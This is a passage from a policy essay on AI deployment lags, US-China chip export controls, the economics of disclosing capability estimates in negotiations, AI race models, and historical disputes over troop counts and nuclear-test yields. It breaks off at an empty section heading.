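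Anthropic wants both tighter controls on chips for China and more exports of American AI to everyone else. Ding argues that controls look worse if AI takes a decade or more to matter, because they push China to develop its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains to avoid future controls. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* makes the same argument, comparing AI that arrives within two or three years with AI that arrives in a decade or more.

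The argument depends on when AI has its effect and when China can manage without American chips. Suppose the capability arrives in 2028 and China can make enough good chips by 2034. With a two-year lag, the effect comes in 2030, when the controls still have four years to work. With a ten-year lag, it comes in 2038, and the controls have done little except encourage a Chinese chip industry. The switching value, the lag at which the conclusion changes, is six years.

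Anthropic would object to the 2034 date. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% as much in 2027. If that gap keeps widening, controls could still be useful after a long lag. Ding's historical evidence helps estimate when the effect will occur, but not when China will become independent in chips, so he could be wrong about the controls even if he is right about the lag.

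Controls can also lengthen China's lag, because a country needs chips to run its models as well as to train them. A lab might match the American frontier and still be unable to serve most of its customers, as happened to DeepSeek with V4 Pro. The size of this effect is uncertain because, as Winter-Levy notes, running models may take fewer top-end chips than training them.

A short timeline doesn't always favour controlling chips and data centres. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the people Winter-Levy describes. It argues that if progress is fast and copying is easy, computing power gives only a temporary advantage, and countries gain more by integrating AI quickly. If progress is slow and bottlenecks persist, control over chips and data centres becomes crucial. The two accounts differ mainly because Georgetown Law's fast case includes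 easy copying. An official who argues for controls because AI is coming soon therefore also has to explain why China couldn't copy the models it is unable to train itself.

Winter-Levy's third strategy, *leverage*, is to trade access to American technology for concessions, such as better security for models or a break with Huawei. He warns that this requires valuing the technology accurately. Washington gives away a strategic asset for little if it sets the value too low, and may lose the deal and the market to China if it sets it too high. That value depends heavily on the deployment lag. A government that expects chips to produce military effects within two years should ask for much more in return than one that expects them to take ten.

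### What adoption data show

Most of the evidence on lags concerns American businesses. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 of them every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), so each business answers every twelve weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether businesses had used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. The new wording almost doubled the reported rate of AI use, according to TechInformed, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable.

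Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that, on the new question, 17.3% of businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% did eleven months later, nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, half of American businesses will be using AI by late 2029. If it follows the S-shaped curve that is common for new technologies, it will reach half around the end of 2028.

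Other measures produce very different adoption rates. The Census figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank with thousands, and among companies with at least 250 employees the rate was 40.7% in October. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared surveys from late 2025 and found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. By September 2026, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Depending on the measure, the lag "until half of American businesses have AI" is either over or will last another two or three years.

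Adopting AI is also easier than integrating it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, of whom 86% had adopted AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had been through Goldman Sachs's training programme, so they may not be typical.

Businesses seem better at predicting their use of AI than its effects. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual rate by October was slightly higher. But in a 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, and only 14% reported a year later that it had.

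*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 and weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP. Among organisations with revenues above $1 billion, the share using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Across all organisations, the share reporting any contribution from AI to operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits from AI may follow large-scale use by more than a year, or may never come for many companies.

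The same survey suggests that reorganisation is the slow step. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. This is weak evidence at best, because the first group has only 92 respondents and McKinsey earns money by advising on such redesigns.

@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* ("Does AI not raise productivity?", 2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their companies used AI, but 89% of the companies had seen no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025.

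### From writing code to releasing software

All these surveys rely on people's own accounts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output directly for more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

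Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in how much people used them in the first three months.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. If the two have equal weight in a single stage, output is

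*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort, and all three quantities start at 1. Raising *X* to 2.8, an increase of 180%, lifts output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would lift it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, and the full model has several stages.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. This may matter, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. We also can't infer the length of the lag from a small rise in releases, because releases may catch up later or stay low.

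### The missing figures for China

A negotiator also needs to know the other side's lag, but comparable evidence about China is scarce. The executive survey didn't include China, and McKinsey's results combine all 97 countries. Ding's best figure is for cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate. This is relevant because companies often use AI through the cloud, but a country that adopted one technology slowly may adopt the next more quickly.

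*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) compared six large countries by training a classifier to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million GitHub commits. It estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in American code, "a shrinking lead over other countries". Public Python code is a poor guide to AI use in banks or armies. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces already buy AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. That shows deployment has begun, but not how long it took or how widely the forces use the systems.

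If the American deployment lag for some effect is 36 months, the evidence is compatible with a Chinese lag of 24 months or 48. With an eight-month American lead, China would reach the effect 4 months before the United States if its lag were 24 months, and 20 months after if its lag were 48.

### Whether AI can shorten its own lag

All these lags could shrink if AI speeds up its own adoption. Ding concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies in this respect, especially if it improves itself. Coding agents can already write the software that connects a model to a company's records, which should shorten integration, and building tools in-house instead of buying them should shorten procurement. It's harder to see how AI would speed up regulatory review or the retraining of an army.

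Shorter lags would favour the side with the lead in models. If AI halved the lags in the example from 36 and 24 months to 18 and 12, A would deploy two months before B instead of four months after. The order reverses once AI cuts both lags by more than a third. A's lag might also shrink more than B's, because A has the better model to help with the work.

Ding doubts that this will happen quickly. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing environments and feedback loops for the agents. He asks how long the same adjustment would take across an economy or an army. One could reply that the engineers did adjust, and that the output of later models may need less cleanup.

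Demirer and colleagues' comparison of tools is better evidence because it covers far more people and three generations of AI. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three generations together raised them by 180% and 30%. Newer tools led to more releases, but the ratio of the increase in releases to the increase in commits fell from more than a quarter to a sixth. So up to early 2026, AI sped up coding much more than the human work that follows it.

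This could change abruptly if AI starts to help with that work. In the simplified formula, 180% more code raises output by 24% when human effort stays the same. If AI also made the human part 50% more productive, output would rise by about 80%. A negotiator who estimated the lag from past adoption would have little warning of the jump.

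## Why parties withhold or shade their assumptions

Each government can probably learn more about its own deployment lag than outsiders can, and each would bargain better if it knew the other's. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explained why states often fail to exchange such information, even when doing so appears to benefit both and the alternative is a war that leaves both worse off.

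### Fearon's condition for a deal

Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing a territory, and A would win a war with probability *p*. Let *c*_A and *c*_B be each side's cost of fighting, measured as a share of the territory's value. War is worth *p* − *c*_A to A, so A will accept any larger share, and B will concede any share smaller than *p* + *c*_B. If both sides know *p*, there is always room for a deal between those two limits.

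Different estimates can remove that room. Let *p*_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *p*_B be B's estimate of A's chance. A now demands at least *p*_A − *c*_A and B concedes at most *p*_B + *c*_B, so a deal requires that

*p*_A − *p*_B ≤ *c*_A + *c*_B

Suppose A puts its chance of winning a war at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and each would lose 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. A demands at least 70% of the territory, and B will give up no more than 60%. No split is acceptable to both because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than their combined losses of 0.2.

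If A shows B some of its strength, and B shows A some of its defences, the estimates might move to 0.7 and 0.6. A would then settle for 60% and B would concede up to 70%, so both would accept any division in between. They still disagree about the odds of winning, but a disagreement of 0.2 or less is small enough for a deal.

Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from information that only one of them has. He accepts that analysts may also disagree because the world is complicated, but sets that explanation aside because it assumes less than full rationality. Much of the disagreement over AI is of this second kind. Forecasters who all have METR's published results still disagree on whether to use a doubling time of 89 or 196 days. More data from the other side wouldn't settle that disagreement,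 but learning which trend it used, and why, might.

Parties are reluctant to share their assumptions because each also wants the best terms it can get. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and Japan might have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

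*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that which disputes end in war depends on chance. Hidden information can therefore make a negotiation more likely to fail without fully explaining why any particular one failed.

### What changes when the contest is an AI race

In an AI negotiation, "prevailing" might mean reaching some stated capability first, and the loss from having no deal includes the risk of an accident that harms both countries. Estimates of that loss are disputed. In the example, a deal would have been possible without any disclosure if each side had estimated its loss at 0.15 instead of 0.1. Evidence that racing is dangerous can therefore make a deal possible, as can evidence about the lead. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will hold out for better terms.

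The prize may also be harder to divide than territory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that the winner of such a race could gain so much power, so suddenly, that describing the outcome as shares of a pie makes little sense. Fearon is generally sceptical of claims that an issue can't be divided, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The US-China dialogue on AI began within trade consultations, which offer many possible concessions, though perhaps none worth as much as a decisive military advantage.

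A third difference is that the balance of power may shift quickly after the parties sign. Suppose both agree that A will be far stronger in two years. A can't commit to not demanding better terms then, so B may prefer to act now. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and an accurate estimate doesn't solve it, because B fears a shift that both sides already expect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers this the more serious of Fearon's two mechanisms in a race for superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the risk of extreme preventive action may rise if rivals merely perceive American AI development as a severe enough threat, even if the AI they fear isn't possible.

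Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, whereas companies hold much of the private information about AI. A government can't disclose test results its companies haven't given it, and the other side may not believe that the government lacks them. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

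### Why talk alone may not help

Fearon shows why the simplest remedy, each side telling the other its estimate, can fail. If B could get better terms by announcing that it was strong, a weak B would make the same announcement, so A would learn nothing from it and make the same demand as before.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when two parties' interests partly agree, the informed party can convey which of several broad ranges the truth lies in, but nothing more precise.

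Suppose that A knows its lead, that B thinks any lead from 0 to 12 months is equally likely, and that B wants to respond to the true figure. A wants B to respond as if the lead were one month longer than it is. If B believed exact figures, A would add a month to each one, and B would learn to subtract it. But A can credibly report whether its lead is above or below four months. B then responds as if the lead were two months or eight, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the lead is exactly four months, A wants B to respond as if it were five, which is equally far from two and eight. A therefore prefers the lower response when its lead is under four months and the higher one when it is over, so it has no reason to lie.

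If A wants to add only half a month, it can credibly distinguish three ranges: 0 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 12 months. If it wants to add three months or more, nothing it says is informative. A negotiator may therefore be unable to believe anything more precise than a vague statement such as "we are well ahead". Asking for a precise number won't help unless the parties' interests move closer or someone can check the number.

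A party can also make a claim credible by accepting a loss or risk that a weaker party wouldn't accept. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and signing alliances. Publicly demonstrating a capability works similarly, as when the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953. In AI, publishing a model's parameters is about the most convincing demonstration, but it also gives the model away.

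Promises about how a country will use its AI are harder to support this way. Patell and Guest point out that a government planning to exploit a decisive advantage would do almost anything to look restrained until it had one. A government's intentions might also change once it had that much power.

### When parties disclose what they can prove

Disclosure is more likely when a party can prove its claims. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied situations in which an informed party may stay silent but can't lie, and found that the party reveals everything.

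In a simple example, A's lead is 2, 4, 8 or 12 months, B thinks each equally likely, and A wants to look as far ahead as possible. If A always stayed silent, B would assume the average, 6.5 months, so A would do better to prove its lead if it were 8 or 12 months. B would then take silence to mean 2 or 4 months, an average of 3, so A would also prove a lead of 4 months. That leaves 2 months as the only lead A gains nothing by proving, so B can infer it from A's silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

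It depends on several conditions that may not hold in negotiations over AI.

- Disclosure has to be cheap. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost stops the process only if it outweighs the gain from disclosing. In the example, an A with a four-month lead gains one month in B's eyes by proving it. If proof costs A more than that is worth, say because it exposes a secret method, A stays silent and B can't tell 2 months from 4.
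- B has to know that A has the information. Otherwise silence may just mean that A never ran the test. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, found that this kind of doubt rules out full truth-telling as a stable outcome.
- The information has to be fresh, if proving it costs anything. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), parties with recent observations pay to certify them and those with old ones stay silent. A government whose last full tests were a year ago might do the same.
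- B's response has to vary with what it learns. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that a policymaker who chooses among a few fixed options leaves room to withhold. If the only options are to ban a chip or allow it, A has no reason to prove anything beyond what tips the decision.

In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) describe another obstacle, especially in bargaining: full disclosure may let the other side take the whole gain from a deal. They apply their result to negotiations in which one party proposes a policy and the other can veto it. Suppose A wants a long joint pause in AI development, while B would like four months and considers eight no better than none. If B proves this, A proposes eight months and B gains nothing from agreeing. If B proves only that its ideal is between three and five months, A risks a refusal by proposing more than six.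 A then does best to propose six months, provided it considers each ideal in the range equally likely and values every extra month the same. B prefers six months to eight, so it gains by disclosing only the range.

Disclosing a switching value, the estimate at which a party would change its decision, can weaken that party's bargaining position. A government that says it will sign a pacing agreement if the doubling time is below 105 days has told its rival exactly what the evidence must show to get its signature. Negotiators have more reason to withhold assumptions about what they would accept than assumptions about measurement, which reveal less of their bargaining position.

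### Incentives to shade in both directions

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that everyone knows in which direction the informed party wants to sway others' beliefs. In AI, a party may want to look strong to one audience and weak to another. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without cyber results, a customer might have inferred that the model did badly, while a regulator might have inferred that it did alarmingly well. Or Moonshot may not have run the tests.

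Officials who want more funding or looser rules for domestic laboratories benefit if a rival looks close, while those defending existing chip controls benefit if the rival looks far behind, because that suggests the controls work. David Sacks, who warned that every month counts, and Chris McGuire, who credited the chip controls, gave nearly the same lead. Both figures were close to what testers had found, so neither is evidence of exaggeration. If either man shaded anything, it would have been an assumption about how much such a lead matters or what caused it, which an estimate in months doesn't include.

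Parties may overstate their own capabilities to deter a rival or get concessions. DeepSeek chose benchmarks for V4 that flattered the model, whatever its reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case where the intention is better documented. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By their account, the Soviet leadership hoped that Americans would believe they were far behind, give up the race and accept Soviet demands. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000.

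A party can also understate its capabilities, to avoid limits or to avoid alarming others. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and assembled its first weapon in 1979 without setting off a race. With AI, a low estimate doesn't require a false statement, because testers who make little effort to get the best out of a model will record a low score. UK AISI acknowledged that this applied to its own tests of open-weight models. If a treaty limited models above a certain score, a government would have a reason to put little effort into testing its own models and not disclose that.

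### Security reasons for secrecy

Parties may withhold details for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as keeping test tasks out of training data. This is the usual justification for private benchmarks such as CAISI's PortBench.

Details of how a model achieved a result can help a rival reproduce it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even without details, showing that something is possible can draw in more competitors. In cyber tests, the results may be dangerous because a record of which programs a model broke into, and how, is useful to attackers until someone fixes the flaws.

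These are good reasons to keep tasks, training methods and unfixed flaws secret, but weaker reasons to withhold whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, or whether an estimate counts unreleased models. Still, disclosing such assumptions can reveal sensitive information. A laboratory that says its estimate includes an unreleased model reveals that the model exists, and disclosing a token budget helps others estimate what an attack would cost. Outsiders also can't easily tell a genuine security concern from an excuse. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic, for example, couldn't judge how many of the company's redactions were necessary.

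### Whether shared information makes a race safer

Another argument is that accurate information is itself dangerous, because rivals who learn that they are close may take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

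A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to two teams. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more compared with what a team gains by cutting corners.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of skill (*μ*) | Disaster risk if teams know no one's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
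|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. In the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, public information is safer than private information but less safe than no information.

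Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, a state with performance *k*_i beats one with *k*_j with probability

e^(*m k*_i) / (e^(*m k*_i) + e^(*m k*_j))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If one state is ahead by 0.1, it wins 55% of the time at *m* = 2 and 88% of the time at *m* = 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so even close rivals have little reason to do it.

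When luck affects who wins, public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness (*m*) is high. In the paper's main illustration, with *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer at about *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the public-information case becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues analysed, so the two papers are consistent. In both, enmity raises the risk and learning their own capability doesn't make states safer. The papers differ in how often a small lead decides the race.

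It is hard to know which case describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues can't measure decisiveness, but they expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one or when progress looks fast and certain. Most frontier models are iterations of earlier ones, and the steady growth of time horizons suggests that effort produces predictable gains. But Kimi K3 arrived months before analysts expected a Chinese model that strong.

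The paper's historical cases are also only illustrations. Khrushchev made his unproven boast in the same month that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the launch proved what Soviet rockets could do. The United States sped up its missile programme after the boast and its satellite programme after the launch. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about how few missiles the Soviet Union had might have prevented the missile race. That is plausible, but the Soviet leadership would have had to prove its own weakness.

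Neither model includes negotiations. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research. *The IAEA Solution* does model a pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, whether the pact prevents a race depends on how far ahead the leader is, so the parties would need an estimate of that lead.

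A negotiator deciding whether to disclose has to weigh a better chance of a deal against a more dangerous race if the talks fail. In the first row of the table, disclosure raises the risk of disaster in an unregulated race from 33% to 42%. If an agreement would reduce that risk to 5% and has a 30% chance without disclosure, the overall risk without disclosure is about 25%. Disclosure then lowers the overall risk only if it raises the chance of an agreement to nearly half. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, disclosure makes the race safer, so it would be worthwhile even if it did not make an agreement more likely.

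## Three earlier negotiations that turned on disputed estimates

In three earlier negotiations, much of the argument over an estimate was about an assumption behind it. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, spent 16 years disagreeing about how many soldiers were in Central Europe and never reached a deal. The United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit, until each country let the other measure one of its explosions. In talks on deep-sea mining, delegates with opposing interests tested their proposals on the same computer model.

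### Counting soldiers in Central Europe

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna in 1973. They covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in the West, and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the East. The West wanted to make war less likely and to reduce the imbalance between the two sides' forces, according to the CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974). The Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* notes that the Soviet delegation objected even to the word "balanced" because it implied that the side with more troops should cut more.

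The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* calls manpower the principal "currency" of the proposed cuts. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact said it had 815,000 ground troops and 182,000 air force personnel in the area, according to the encyclopaedia article *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*. NATO's count of the same forces was well over 100,000 higher. NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* reports that NATO presented new statistics that December, in which the Eastern ground armies outnumbered its own by more than 150,000.

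NATO wanted both sides to come down to the same troop level, so any change in a side's starting count changed its required cut by the same number. By Western data, the Warsaw Pact would have had to remove about 240,000 troops and NATO 90,000 to 100,000, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*. If the true Eastern total was 150,000 lower, the Warsaw Pact's cut would have been only about 90,000, no larger than NATO's, and the same treaty would have looked like an even trade instead of a large Eastern concession.

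A count of manpower depends on rules about whom to include. One army may use conscripts to build roads and guard warehouses while another hires civilians, so a rule that counts everyone in uniform makes the first army look larger. The count also depended on which countries the area covered. The Soviet delegation wanted to leave Hungary out or, if it was included, to add Allied forces in Italy. A compromise gave Hungary a special status, which kept some 40,000 Soviet troops outside the negotiated cuts.

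NATO's figure was also less settled than it looked to the other side. An instruction now in the CIA's archive required American delegates to record a formal reservation if an allied conference voted for totals "materially higher" than the ones it had agreed in June. Equipment estimates changed too. In 1974, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) raised their joint estimate of Warsaw Pact tanks in the area from 15,500 to 16,000 and planned to update it every quarter (CIA and DIA, 1974).

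Disclosing totals did little to resolve this. The two sides would have needed figures for individual units and a right to visit barracks to find the source of a 150,000 gap. They exchanged updated totals in 1980, but still had no agreed way of checking them. For years the United States insisted that both sides agree on the number of Eastern troops before signing a treaty. A later paper in the CIA's archive reports that the President authorised American officials to explore whether the West could postpone agreement on the data if the Soviet Union accepted verifiable reductions. The parties can do without an agreed starting number if inspectors can count the troops that remain, but each side has to accept that its own cut may turn out larger than the other's.

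The Vienna talks ended in 1989 without reducing any forces. By then the two alliances were preparing for new talks on conventional weapons and had published rival counts covering a much larger part of Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed the counts side by side.

| | Warsaw Pact forces, NATO's count | NATO forces, NATO's count | Warsaw Pact forces, Eastern count | NATO forces, Eastern count |
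|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 16,424 | 59,470 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 14,458 | 71,560 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 3,977 | 7,876 | 7,130 |
| Helicopters | 3,700 | 2,419 | 2,785 | 5,270 |

Concealment can't explain all of this. The Warsaw Pact counted about 8,000 more of its own tanks than NATO did, but it also counted nearly twice as many NATO tanks as NATO did. Part of the gap arose because the two sides counted stored equipment differently. The Eastern figures for aircraft included only aircraft whose main mission was to support ground forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. The two counts also differ on which side had more helicopters.

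Even an outside count didn't settle the matter. NATO counted 3.09 million Warsaw Pact troops and 2.21 million of its own. But the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, had put NATO slightly ahead, with 2.34 million to 2.14 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. NATO's report attributed such discrepancies to different counting rules and definitions.

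The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the two alliances signed in November 1990, set equal limits for each alliance on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It defined each category and included rules for equipment in storage. Every country had to list its equipment unit by unit, and the others could send inspectors to the listed sites. Inspectors could then detect a false entry by counting the tanks at a particular base, which was not possible with a false total of 815,000 soldiers because it listed no locations.

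Better data doesn't fully explain why the new talks succeeded. Before they began, the Soviet Union had announced that it would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", as the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported. NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, rejected the Eastern claim of rough parity but was ready to negotiate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. The historian Bluth, working from Eastern archives, writes that the Warsaw Pact had wanted to preserve its advantages in the MBFR talks while constraining West Germany's forces. With those aims, it might have refused the West's terms even if both sides had agreed on the count.

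### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit came from bargaining within the American government. The director of its arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the Secretary of Defense then insisted on at least 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says the higher figure probably won because it interfered least with American weapons development.

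American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from the waves it sent through the Earth. They measured the waves at many stations and averaged the results into a magnitude, mb. The relation between magnitude and yield *Y*, in kilotons, is

mb = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*)

where *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield. The Americans had few reliable yields for Soviet tests, so they relied mainly on their own tests in Nevada and on French ones in the Sahara.

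The hidden assumption was that the ground transmits seismic waves equally well everywhere. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of their energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well, so an explosion there looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. The United States had evidence of the problem from its own 1965 test on an Alaskan island, where the Nevada formula put the yield of an 80-kiloton explosion at 300 kilotons.

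To correct for the geology, seismologists subtract a constant *c* from the magnitude. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, even a small correction has a large effect on the estimated yield, dividing it by 10^(*c*/*b*). If *b* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.35, the divisor is 10^0.467, or about 2.9, so an initial estimate of 440 kilotons falls to 150.

In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) give a Nevada formula in which *b* is 0.8. They also note that the largest Soviet magnitudes rose to about 6.2 after 1976, when both countries began to observe the limit. The table applies their formula to a test of that magnitude.

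| Correction | Estimated yield | Basis for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 631 kilotons | Nevada formula as it stands |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons | Value the US government adopted in 1977 |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | Middle of the range in a 1988 study for Congress |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons | Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk |

Every row uses the same seismic waves, and only the correction changes. With the first correction, the test looks like a flagrant violation. With the last, the estimate is close enough to the limit that ordinary errors could explain the excess. The estimate falls to the 150-kiloton limit at a correction of about 0.5, which is the switching value.

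The government chose 0.2 deliberately. In 1976 the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet yields well above the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. A year later the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data indicated. Its members wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, so what looked like a geological constant also included their judgement about which error would be worse. The smaller correction reduced the chance of missing a violation but increased the chance of finding one where there was none.

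The consequences lasted for more than a decade. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established and concluded that the United States shouldn't enter arms control agreements without ironclad verification. According to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, those who suspected cheating put the yields of Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest were all close to 150 kilotons.

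Officials also confused random error with the error from geology. They described American estimates as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or lower. If the errors are independent, the chance of two such tests both registering that low is less than 1 in 1,600. A country trying to cheat can't rely on random error, because it is as likely to make a test look bigger as smaller. The error from geology affects every test at a site in the same direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

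The Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), applied the same methods to both countries' tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the estimation method, and so did about as many American ones. Any country that tests close to the limit can be expected to have some estimates above it. The study found that the Soviet results were consistent with compliance.

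Its project director was van der Vink, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site, so these two accounts aren't independent of each other or of the dispute. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also concluded, from its own statistical study, that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. The laboratory designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union.

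### What the joint experiment settled

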